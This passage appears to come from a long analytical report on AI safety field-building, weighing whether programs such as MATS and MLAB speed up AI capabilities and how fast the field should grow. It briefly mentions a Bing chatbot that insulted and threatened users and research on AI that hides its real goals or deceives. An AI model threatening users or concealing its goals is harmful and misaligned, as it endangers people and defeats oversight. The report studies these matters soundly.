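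Habryka doubted his own judgement more generally. He suspected that part of his feeling was ordinary alienation from a community that had become more professional and lost things he liked. He noted that people in this position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the past. He also felt threatened by the growing expectation that alignment researchers should have advanced machine-learning skills.

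Habryka and Pace gave up a project that they had spent a year and a half building and could still have funded. This is good evidence that they believed what they wrote, but they could still have been mistaken. Pace's interviews also gave some evidence against their view, because members described benefits that Pace hadn't known about.

It is also unclear how much harm career motives do. In most sciences, ambitious people do useful work because they can't easily build a reputation on bad results. That is less true of a pre-paradigmatic field. The case against fast growth is strongest here, since newcomers who can't judge the research will tend to rely on the researcher's reputation.

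### Whether programs could select for motives

MATS had several practices that might have discouraged careerists, although it introduced most of them for other reasons. It required background knowledge and a research plan, and it asked applicants complex questions about AI safety. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* says that MATS also paid significantly less than the median scholar could get from an industry internship.

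A determined careerist could get past all of these rules. Anyone can learn the arguments for taking AI risk seriously from a free course, and a person can understand a danger well enough to write a good research plan without caring about it. The pay was still well above comparable academic salaries, so it would hardly have deterred a PhD student. Someone who wanted a job at a leading AI company might also accept a few months of lower pay for a reference. MATS offered no evidence in its 2023 reply that the rules had kept such people out.

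Later evidence about participants' motives is mixed. The MATS alumni who would have taken part without a stipend may have cared about the work, or may have had enough money to work unpaid to advance their careers. Many alumni valued the program for strengthening their CVs, but this would also matter to sincere researchers, since they need jobs.

Habryka later claimed that half of the people finishing a MATS round couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. An alumnus of the fourth and eighth rounds thought this was somewhat true, but said that most participants were very concerned about the risk. The alumnus also recalled that an online safety course was required before the fourth round but not before the eighth, so MATS seems to have relaxed one of its safeguards. Some people in the discussion argued that a person can build useful research tools without believing that AI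 threatens humanity. A critic answered that a training program can't control what people do after they leave, so choosing them for their motives is the best way to influence it.

### Lightcone after the offices

Habryka was still worried in September 2023, when he discussed the problem with his friend kave in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*. His friend encouraged him to build good things and lead by example, because a community is made of what its members do. Habryka replied that he built infrastructure, whose value depended on the people who used it. He feared that LessWrong would mainly become a way for AI companies to recruit. He also didn't know what to tell promising young researchers who trusted the people around them too much and overlooked the incentives those people faced.

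By then Lightcone was turning its hotel into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programs. Lighthaven charges for most things, much as the researcher from the old offices had recommended, and Habryka has said this makes relationships there less sycophantic. About 10 to 20 people are based there permanently, including Lightcone's staff, whereas more than 100 had lasting access to the old offices.

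In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that Lighthaven had earned about $3.2 million that year and cost about $3.6 million, so customers covered nearly 90% of its costs. Lightcone still needed about $2 million in donations to keep all its projects going through 2026. The appeal describes fixing bad incentives in the community as part of Lightcone's job and calls its influence on how the world is dealing with AI "probably for the better". That is more positive than anything Habryka wrote when the offices closed, though an appeal for donations is likely to be.

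Habryka returned to the subject in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), an essay about movements that grow until their founders can no longer protect them. It includes a parable about a scientist whose discoveries attract many others to her field. Some of them publish flashy results on easier, related problems, careerists follow, and 20 years later the original problems are still unsolved. One reader found the ending unrealistic, arguing that people would still remember and use her discoveries even if progress then slowed.

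Habryka wrote that he sometimes considers quitting. In the comments, he estimated that more than half of the field's talent now works at the leading AI companies, and thought that those companies' incentives heavily influence the field's views on how hard alignment is. In 2023 he and Pace had worried mostly about what their own community and its funders rewarded. Another reader objected that powerful outsiders can usually take over a divided group more easily than an organised one. Habryka answered that a loose movement led by whoever has the most prestige is neither well organised nor hard to take over. He said he would feel better about AI safety if it had formal membership and something like courts, but that he was somewhat burned out on trying to defend it.

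## How training safety engineers could speed up AI capabilities

Critics of the training programs worried about capabilities spillover, in which safety work or training speeds up capabilities research as a side effect. Graduates could take jobs in capabilities research. Even those who stayed in safety and cared only about alignment could produce results that also made AI more useful, which would attract investment. Recruiters who told talented people that AI would soon transform the world could leave some of them more eager to build it than to make it safe.

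### What MLAB taught

The worry about graduates' jobs applied most obviously to MLAB, the engineering bootcamp. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, its organisers offered free travel, housing and food. Twenty-eight people took part in January 2022. For the second round, Redwood planned about eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week.

The first group started with PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, and wrote their own version of part of it, including the procedure that calculates how to adjust a network to reduce its errors. They also built an image-recognition network from scratch. In the second week, they built BERT and GPT-2, two language models that are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They then trained these models further on particular tasks and learned to split training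 across several processors, each using different data.

The third week covered more advanced ways of distributing the work, in which each processor holds only some of a model's layers or only part of each layer. Developers need these methods when a model is too big for one processor, so the methods are most useful to companies that train the largest models. Participants also studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and applied it to language models.

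Some of the exercises were closer to alignment. Participants tried to work out what was happening inside the networks they had built, and could spend an optional day on getting a model to reveal what it knows and question alignment researchers. But many were surprised that there wasn't more about alignment. Redwood acknowledged in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that the content was "basically all related to understanding and working with ML systems". Shlegeris, who designed much of the curriculum, thought alignment research on these systems took the same skills as understanding them in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later. He also thought the best curriculum for machine-learning jobs outside Redwood would be "not that different".

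If Shlegeris was right about the skills, teaching people to do alignment experiments at the bootcamp necessarily made them more attractive to AI companies too. But the effect was probably modest. Participants were already strong programmers who knew some university mathematics, and they could have learned the same material elsewhere. Redwood also strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or other causes popular with effective altruists, though people with other plans could apply.

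Several participants were working full time on alignment by the time Redwood advertised the second round. Most of the others were probably still students, so it was too early to tell how many would go into capabilities research. The bootcamps could also draw people into safety. For example, Max Nadeau was in college when someone offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a Redwood bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He later interned at Redwood and now helps make grants for technical safety research.

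### Filters against capabilities careers

Kidd worried that MLAB might help participants get hired as capabilities researchers, and so speed up capabilities too much for the benefit it brought to alignment. He wanted programs to choose people who were very likely to go into safety research, which would also save money and staff time, both scarcer after FTX collapsed.

He suggested that bootcamps require participants to take AGI Safety Fundamentals first and interview applicants about their motives. He also suggested paying about 30% less than a technology internship and offering slightly less prestige, so that people who planned to leave safety afterwards would go elsewhere instead. He also proposed recruiting people who already had machine-learning skills rather than teaching those skills to others, which MATS was trying. This is less risky because someone who can already get a capabilities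 job doesn't become much more employable by attending a safety program. But a program that accepts only skilled people can't do much to increase the number of people with those skills.

Interviews and low pay can discourage applicants who already want a capabilities job, but people can also change their minds later. Some may join a capabilities team because they think it will make AI safer. Habryka believed this was roughly Anthropic's strategy, with careful people building advanced models so that they would have influence when AI became dangerous. He was sceptical because the plan depended on trusting the company's leaders. But someone who sincerely believed in the plan could do the reading, accept the lower pay and give excellent answers about AI risk in an interview.

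### How many capabilities researchers is one safety researcher worth?

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS said it believed that most of its scholars would have gone into AI anyway, because the typical scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. It also estimated that one more typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers. It therefore argued that even if a cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which it considered very unlikely, the other scholars would do far more good than those few did harm.

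This argument implies a break-even condition. Suppose that a program adds *s* people to safety research and *c* people to capabilities research, compared with what would have happened without it. If one extra safety researcher does enough good to offset the harm from *r* extra capabilities researchers, the program does net good when

s·r > c

The claim that scholars would have entered AI anyway is about *c*, and it is plausible. *c* could even be negative if a program draws people away from capabilities work. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 21% mentioned working at a technology company outside alignment. But one respondent to the 2024 alumni survey probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that this change was for the better.

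The same reasoning applies to *s*, since many scholars would have worked on safety anyway. If half of a cohort of 60 go into safety, and a fifth of those wouldn't have done so without the program, then *s* is 6. A fifth is about the share of additional safety workers that BlueDot Impact's staff credited to their course. The table uses the top of MATS's range for capabilities researchers, so *c* is 5.

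| Exchange rate r | Extra safety researchers needed to break even | s·r when s = 6 | Net effect when c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60 | Good |
| 5 | 1 | 30 | Good |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | Harmful |

Whether the program does good or harm depends mostly on the exchange rate *r*, which nobody has measured. At MATS's rates, the program does so much good that the other numbers hardly matter, but at a rate of 0.5 it does harm with the same graduates.

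MATS based its estimate on the beliefs that most capabilities researchers worked on "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve. The first belief concerns typical capabilities researchers, and MATS alumni may not be typical. Habryka suspected that people who think about advanced AI all day are much better than the average AI researcher at bringing it about. If an alumnus on a capabilities team speeds up progress as much as ten typical researchers, MATS's range of 5 to 10 falls to between 0.5 and 1.

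Someone from MATS gave a very different figure in a 2026 discussion, writing that one new safety researcher probably offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 wasn't a crazy estimate. The commenter didn't explain the change. Capabilities research may well have become so crowded that one more person makes less difference, but the estimate rose tenfold without any new measurement, so it is little more than an intuition.

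### If alignment is very hard

The most serious objection to MATS's argument is that safety research may not accomplish much. A commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* made this point while interpreting another reader's view. Training more people to work on alignment does more good than harm if the problem is fairly easy, but if it is very hard, they may make little progress and any speedup in capabilities would still happen.

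Beliefs about whether current kinds of safety research can succeed can have a large effect on the exchange rate *r*. Suppose a safety researcher would be worth ten capabilities researchers if this research can succeed, and nothing if it can't. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it can should use an exchange rate of 5, and someone who thinks the chance is 5% should use 0.5. These two people could disagree about whether to fund a training program even if they agreed on every fact about its graduates.

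This calculation may be too favorable to the programs. If research is unlikely to succeed in time, extra years become more valuable, because governments could use them to slow or stop the development of AI. But people who work on safety do more than research. A commenter in the 2026 discussion thought that most current alignment work was useless but that people in the field did a lot of good by helping others understand the danger. Graduates who did this well would be useful even if alignment was too hard for them to solve.

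### The ratio and the speed

Another commenter defended the programs with hypothetical numbers in the same discussion, which was about *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this much better, and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of the alumni would go into capabilities.

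Whether the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is the right measure depends on how safety research helps. Suppose that building dangerous AI takes a fixed amount of capabilities work, *W*, measured in researcher-years. *K* capabilities researchers finish it in *W/K* years, during which *S* safety researchers do *S·W/K* researcher-years of work. This total is proportional to *S/K*, so the commenter is right to look at the ratio if total safety work is what matters.

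For example, if 10,000 capabilities researchers would take ten years, 10,500 would take about nine and a half. Over the full ten years, 1,000 safety researchers would do 10,000 years of work, while 1,500 would do about 14,300 in the shorter time. The world would lose almost six months but gain 43% more safety research. This also gives a rough value for *r*, because small additions improve the ratio only if *s* times *K/S* is greater than *c*. With the commenter's starting numbers, *r* is 10, the top of MATS's range. For *r* to be 100, there would have to be 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

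But doubling the number of researchers doesn't always double progress, especially where each discovery depends on the one before. In the example, total progress on safety still increases as long as 50% more researchers get at least 5% more done, so the commenter's conclusion holds even if the extra researchers are much less productive than the existing ones.

It doesn't hold if calendar time matters most. More alignment researchers wouldn't necessarily help governments pass laws faster, and the public needs time to adjust. Someone who cares mainly about these things should look at the absolute speed of capabilities research and count the lost six months as the main effect. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because AI companies also need computing power, and 5% more researchers wouldn't necessarily make them 5% faster.

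Someone also objected to how the commenter sorted people, arguing that researchers who make today's systems behave well might be speeding up capabilities if their methods won't work on much more intelligent systems. Counting those researchers on the capabilities side could reverse the result.

### How many alumni went into capabilities work

The best-known figure comes from the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, in which one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were working or interning on AI capabilities. MATS originally published 7%, but corrected it because two of the five people counted hadn't finished the program before winter 2023–24, and two others had answered after the period the statistics covered. Including the two late respondents would have given 3 out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS thought this would be misleading because the statistics left out other alumni who had also answered late.

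MATS published the three alumni's descriptions of their work. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which does the initial training of models on huge amounts of text. Another did both alignment and pretraining there. The third was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound like capabilities research. So the category left out some alumni and probably included one who didn't belong.

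People at companies that build frontier models are especially hard to classify. Alumni on the companies' safety teams usually described their work as alignment, but some also chose capabilities. A researcher who gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The 2025 alumni survey doesn't help much, because MATS sorted responses by type of employer, not by what people did there.

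The 2024 survey may also have missed some alumni in capabilities jobs. If one in ten of the 85 alumni who didn't respond had such a job, the share for all alumni would be about 6%, more than four times the published figure.

The person from MATS who gave the exchange rate of 100 also reported more worrying data. MATS's long-term records of alumni careers showed about eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, compared with about 35 in alignment jobs for each one in capabilities in the 2024 survey. By MATS's count, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, so the eight-to-one ratio suggests that roughly 10% work in capabilities. That would be about six people in a cohort of 63, the size of the winter 2023–24 cohort. In 2023, MATS had thought even one to five very unlikely. The comment doesn't include MATS's criteria for classifying jobs, so the comparison is rough.

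If a program caused all of its participants' careers, and eight of them work in safety for each one in capabilities, it does net good when *r* is above one eighth, which would be a very favourable result. If it caused only one in five of the safety careers but all of the capabilities careers, *r* would have to be above about 0.6. Some of the capabilities workers would presumably have gone into that work anyway, which would lower the threshold again.

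### Training from human feedback

Graduates who stay in safety can still speed up capabilities if AI companies find their results useful. Habryka thought this had happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI worked on RLHF because they wanted to align AI. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

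Christiano (2023) defended this work in a LessWrong post that January. He guessed that his own contribution at OpenAI had brought powerful AI only a few days closer. Habryka disagreed in the comments, estimating that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only major difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed companies by saying offensive things, and RLHF gave developers much finer control over what a model said.

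Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT for ordinary users and made it easy to try, and most people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released. He expected that training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought others would have developed RLHF, and gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka found the example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued strongly enough that the work was harmful.

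Part of the dispute about money was a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including by companies such as Google, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. By that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up advanced AI. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards advanced AI and that ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

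Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after reports that it was the fastest-growing consumer product ever.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, took this as evidence that companies couldn't make a viable product without it. But a commenter pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself a lot, which some older models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that RLHF doesn't improve a model's good answers much but does more to prevent bad ones. This would support Habryka's argument,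 because a company worried about its reputation cares a lot about preventing bad answers.

Christiano thought there was a better argument that safety-motivated people like him had done harm by helping to train language models at all. This argument matters more for the training programs than the dispute about RLHF, because many newcomers can help a company train its next model, while few will invent a technique as influential as RLHF.

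Kidd was still undecided three years later. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people want a faster plane once they trust it to land in the right place, and that he was "50-50" on RLHF. He thought someone else would have developed it before long, and that the safety field had been too small to do much with an extra year or two. ChatGPT had also helped the field grow, and more capable models had made some kinds of safety research possible. These are good reasons to think the delay would have been less valuable than it sounds, but they don't show that speeding up capabilities was good.

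### Enthusiasm for building advanced AI

Habryka also worried about people who never joined a training program or a safety team. In October 2022, he wrote that one of the main effects of talking about alignment was that more people became excited about advanced AI and interested in racing to build it. Learning about the danger didn't seem to have made them more cautious. In January 2023, he added that ideas from the alignment community had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the community seemed to have sped up AI a good deal. He thought he would prefer a world without the three companies, but was quite uncertain. In the discussion about closing the Lightcone Offices, someone who had helped run them said that a huge part of what the offices did was lead people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

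Commenters disagreed about how much the community had sped up AI. One estimated about five years. Another thought it might have started the race up to ten years early but brought the finish forward by less than four, because cheaper computer chips would eventually have led somebody else to try. A third listed prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who would have worked on AI anyway.

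All these estimates cover the community's whole history, most of which came before the training programs. ChatGPT was available to the public by the end of 2022 and must have created far more enthusiasm than a reading course with a few hundred participants. One commenter in the 2026 discussion similarly argued that future programs would speed up AI much less than earlier efforts might have, because so many people and companies were already interested in it. Bergal, whose employer funds MATS and many similar programs, acknowledges that they can do harm, including by giving influence to the wrong people, but concludes that they have done much more good overall.

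Habryka took a more favourable view in 2026 than he had in 2022. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for the AI companies must also credit it with the widespread concern about AI risk, which might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. But he still thought some programs were predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward them for helping others understand what is happening, rather than for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. A safety team at a frontier AI company could arguably be either kind of place.

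## Whether the field should have grown quickly or slowly

If training more safety researchers also brings advanced AI closer, it is worth doing only if the extra people can get enough done in the time that remains. That depends on how easily they can divide up the research and on how long newcomers take to become useful.

### Serial and parallel research

Parallel research is work that people can split up and do at the same time. Ten people can test how a language model behaves in a thousand situations in about a tenth of the time one person would need. In serial research, each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra people don't help much. For example, somebody has to find the right concept before anyone can prove a theorem about it.

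In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, argued that serial time was scarcer than work people could do in parallel. He wrote *A note about differential technological development* in response to researchers who admitted that their work advanced capabilities but thought it advanced alignment more. In his example, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 years of one person's work. People can do 900 of those years in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if the field gets all 900 years of parallel work in exchange.

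The same numbers show how big the field would need to be, which Soares didn't work out. Four people could do the serial pieces while 36 others did the rest, so 40 capable people would finish in 25 years, and 4,000 would be no faster. But Soares allowed for most people being ineffective, and thought it might take 1,800 of them ten years to do 900 years' worth of parallel work. At that rate, finishing the parallel work in 25 years would take 720 people, more than twice the number of technical researchers in 2022, so some growth would have helped even in this model.

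Soares thought the alignment work that has to be done in sequence was mostly theory, such as understanding what minds are and how to aim one at a goal. He suspected that a field sometimes has to train a whole generation in flawed concepts before anyone finds better ones. If alignment needs even one such generation, training programs are essential but may take decades to produce results.

He also doubted that research leads speed one another up. A new lead usually starts a new direction, and good assistants might at best double a lead's pace. If every direction takes 30 years, a hundred leads will take as long as one. Soares acknowledged that some directions are probably shorter than others. In that case trying several helps, but each added lead saves less time than the last. If each direction is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 50 years, a single lead would take 30 years on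 average, the fastest of three would take 20, and the fastest of nine would take 14. No number of leads could bring the time below ten years.

One reader objected that Soares's examples of serial work all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when countries assign more people to it in wartime. Someone replied that nobody yet knew how to align advanced AI even in principle, and that the field could use an enormous number of engineers once it had a framework. Another reader thought rough practical know-how might be enough to align AI about as capable as people, which could then help align its successors. People therefore have good reason to want a much bigger field if they expect alignment to be an engineering problem, and more time if they expect it to be a conceptual one.

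### Kidd's reasons for growing

Kidd's memo of May 2023 gives five brief reasons for running more alignment projects in parallel. The first was his fear that advanced AI would arrive before the existing teams could finish. Soares shared this fear but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Kidd's reasoning holds up fairly well, though. If advanced AI is five years away, the field can't solve a problem that takes 25 serial years, whatever it does. Research can only make a difference if a shorter effort is enough, and in that case more people probably help. The exception is if governments or companies can be persuaded to slow down, because saving time might then help more than adding people.

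Kidd also wanted agendas that would fail for different reasons, and the earlier example of ten teams showed that the benefit could be large. However, a field can grow a great deal without becoming more varied. Moving people from popular agendas to neglected ones would add variety even if the field stayed the same size.

Another reason to grow quickly was that a field without a paradigm needs more plans, especially for the worst case. Newcomers have supplied some. During MATS, Hobbhahn concluded that the biggest danger was AI that hides its real goals and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research. But somebody also has to judge the plans, and without a paradigm there is no agreed way to do that. Ten times as many plans could leave experienced researchers with less time to improve the good ones.

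Kidd expected new funders to need chief executives and technical heads who understood alignment and shared the field's aims, and to hire worse people if they couldn't find any. This is a good reason to train people quickly, because an organisation's early hires often choose the next ones. The British government's institute, founded later that year, was the kind of employer Kidd had in mind. But an organisation looking for a technical head in 2023 needed someone with experience, and someone who had started a reading course that spring would not have qualified. The argument therefore supports training people before the demand appears more strongly than it supports rushing to train them afterwards.

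Finally, Kidd thought alignment organisations should stay small, because they lose focus when they outgrow their ability to manage research. Redwood's chief executive had come to regret growing too quickly, which supports this view. But if existing organisations can't expand much, the field has to grow by founding new ones, and each of those needs one of the scarce leads, which limits how fast the field can grow.

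In a comment on *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS conceded that "more careful serial research seems prudent" if advanced AI is far off, because growing quickly is risky. But its managers already expected advanced AI fairly soon, and since the summer of 2022 they had been trying to run as much research in parallel as the supply of mentors and good applicants allowed. Most of Kidd's other reasons would still make sense if advanced AI were 40 years away, but only as reasons to grow eventually.

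### Aschenbrenner and Shimi

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the field was far too small. He compared the usual estimate of 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 people doing machine-learning research, a guess based partly on the 30,000 who had attended a single conference. That is more than 300 to one, but most of the 100,000 weren't trying to build advanced AI. OpenAI is a fairer comparison. Aschenbrenner counted about seven of its roughly 400 staff working on how to align superhuman systems, or about one in 57. McAleese's broader count of 20 safety researchers would make it one in 20.

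Aschenbrenner also thought most of the 300 were doing the wrong kind of work. In his view, the theorists were too removed from real AI systems, and research on networks' inner mechanisms was unlikely to be ready if advanced AI came soon. He expected RLHF to stop working once models did things that people couldn't evaluate. He was still optimistic, because he saw alignment as a machine-learning problem that researchers could solve by experiment. He wanted the best people in machine learning to work on it in billion-dollar projects, and compared this to Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop covid vaccines quickly.

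This would be a very different way to grow from running more bootcamps. Leading machine-learning researchers already know how to choose experiments and direct a team, so they would need much less of a mentor's time, although they would still have to learn which safety problems matter. MATS also wanted more scholars with research experience, and hoped to raise the share who were postdocs from about 10% in 2023. But its advertising relied on the AI safety community to reach them, and MATS admitted this wasn't working.

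Shimi thought that training people could be a way of avoiding the hard part. After Refine, Shimi wrote in Conjecture's retrospective that a program for creating new researchers leaves "the next generation" to work out what would actually solve alignment and who would be best at it. This approach might be right with enough time, because trained people train others and the benefits compound, but Shimi didn't think there was enough. If the number of senior researchers doubles every 2.1 years, as in the most optimistic row of the earlier growth model, it nearly quadruples in four years but rises by only about 40% in one.

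Shimi's argument is narrower than it looks because it depends on Shimi having a research plan that seemed neglected and believing that most other field-builders were better at field-building. Shimi acknowledged that someone without ideas about the hard questions might still do best to pass those questions on. But the people with the best ideas are often the ones newcomers most need as mentors, and if all of them followed Shimi's example, the programs would lose their most important supervisors.

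### How long a newcomer has

Wasil estimated that a strong newcomer could be leading others within a year or two. Someone who entered the field in 2022 could therefore have been doing so by 2023 or 2024, and someone who entered in 2026 could be doing so by 2027 or 2028.

By then AI may be doing the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects what it calls a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down considerably. The table shows how long people could spend as research leads before the end of 2027.

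| Entered the field | Could lead from | Time as a lead by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 0 to 6 months |

If the forecast is right, speed mattered a lot in 2022. If a program had waited two years so that it could grow more carefully, its graduates would have lost about half of their time as leads. But this depends on how long training takes. Someone who entered in mid-2022 and needed five years, as many PhD students do, would not be ready until mid-2027.

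Hobbhahn seems to fit the faster estimate only if his preparation is counted from 2022, when he began safety research on the side. He founded Apollo after doing MATS in early 2023, but he had learned about the dangers of advanced AI in his first week of university in 2015 and then studied machine learning up to PhD level to prepare. MATS probably saved him time at the end of this long preparation.

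The forecast is uncertain. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as AI has historically, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026 was under 4% even in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. The methods in the new forecast also produce different dates, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

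Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028, which leaves the same range for its happening later or never. They also want an industry pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, people who entered the field in 2026 could have years to work, and the field might get some of the serial time Soares wanted. Training a beginner to lead research in late 2026 is therefore largely a bet that the forecast is wrong or that governments and companies will slow down. The bet is defensible because those are also the cases in which human researchers have the most time to make a difference.

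### What AI does to the value of training

AI could make each safety researcher far more valuable. In a post collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd tried to work out how fast the field should grow by assuming that AI would make every safety researcher 30 times as productive for about three years. Each would then do the equivalent of 90 years of work, and 600 people would do 54,000 years' worth. But if AI does nearly all of that work, computing power may be the limit, and an extra person may add little.

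The employers who told MATS in late 2025 that AI would reduce demand for junior technical work also expected it to increase demand for research taste. At the time, technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but most expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years.

A year later, AI had made progress on part of research taste as well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments and interpret the results for eight machine-learning problems, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. They recruited 24 human experts to do the same. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same results with less than half the computing time. An average attempt cost $282, against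 $9,123 for an expert.

Each attempt used one processor and ran one experiment at a time, so the gain was in serial time. If the same gain applied to Soares's 25-year pieces, they would take about 11 years. But Soares was mostly worried about finding new concepts, and Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems. They examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so the lack of new components may be due more to the tasks than to the models. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

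AI has also done well on alignment problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results.

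Models have done less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. In the best-known result, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for human agreement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the papers people went on to publish in four areas of computer science, and found that models were better at identifying a field's broad directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. But this test measures resemblance to human research, so a good idea that nobody else had would lower a model's score.

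Together these results suggest that AI is taking over measurable, parallel work first. That lowers the value of training people to run experiments, which the engineering bootcamps did best. If the efficiency of models in *TasteVal* keeps doubling every three months, as it has since December 2025, it will rise 16-fold while a newcomer spends a year learning to design experiments. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous researcher frmsaul (2026) expects people to remain useful for deciding what to measure, working out how AI could be dangerous and interpreting surprising results.

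Those skills are hard to teach to beginners. People have usually developed judgement by doing the junior work that AI now does. The employers MATS interviewed said that junior engineers often accepted bad AI-written code that experienced ones would have caught. Programs may therefore need more mentor time per trainee. But trainees who use AI can run many more experiments in a year and see the results, which could help them learn faster. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

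### The case for continued training in 2026

Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* begins with the argument that if you persuade one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, you nearly double what you would have achieved alone. The argument works best when careers are long. Suppose that finding and training this person takes three months of your time. If 30 years remain and the person needs two years to become useful, you gain 28 years of work. If only 18 months remain and the person needs one year, you gain six months, twice the time you spent, but if the person needs all 18 months, you gain nothing.

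Bergal's evidence that such efforts work is a 2023 survey by what is now Coefficient Giving. Of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60% said that a program or organisation funded by Bergal's team was among the four main influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours, which a fifth of them named, cites the survey in arguing that AI safety wouldn't have grown nearly as much without deliberate field-building. But the survey left out most people who had tried the field and given up, and people can name a program as an influence even if they would have had the same career without it.

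The survey also provides little evidence about teaching people to do research, though its evidence for introducing them to the subject is better. University groups got 82 mentions, while Redwood's two programs got 7, MATS got 6 and the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals got 5. Those programs were still new in 2023, so they had had less time to influence anyone.

One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who started in the next year would never catch up with AI as researchers, and already favored putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Bergal replied that people often did useful work within a year, including some university students, but agreed that the objection had some force for high-school students. Another commenter replied that most people in AI safety were useful for reasons other than research ability. The first commenter accepted that the argument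 was much weaker for policy and communications, but said that newcomers who couldn't contribute to research would find it harder to get mentors and collaborators.

The field may also soon have much more money to spend. One commenter expected large donations from people who had become rich at Anthropic, and thought the field would then be short of good people and projects to fund. Programs take time to set up, so organisers who wait for the money won't have graduates ready when it arrives.
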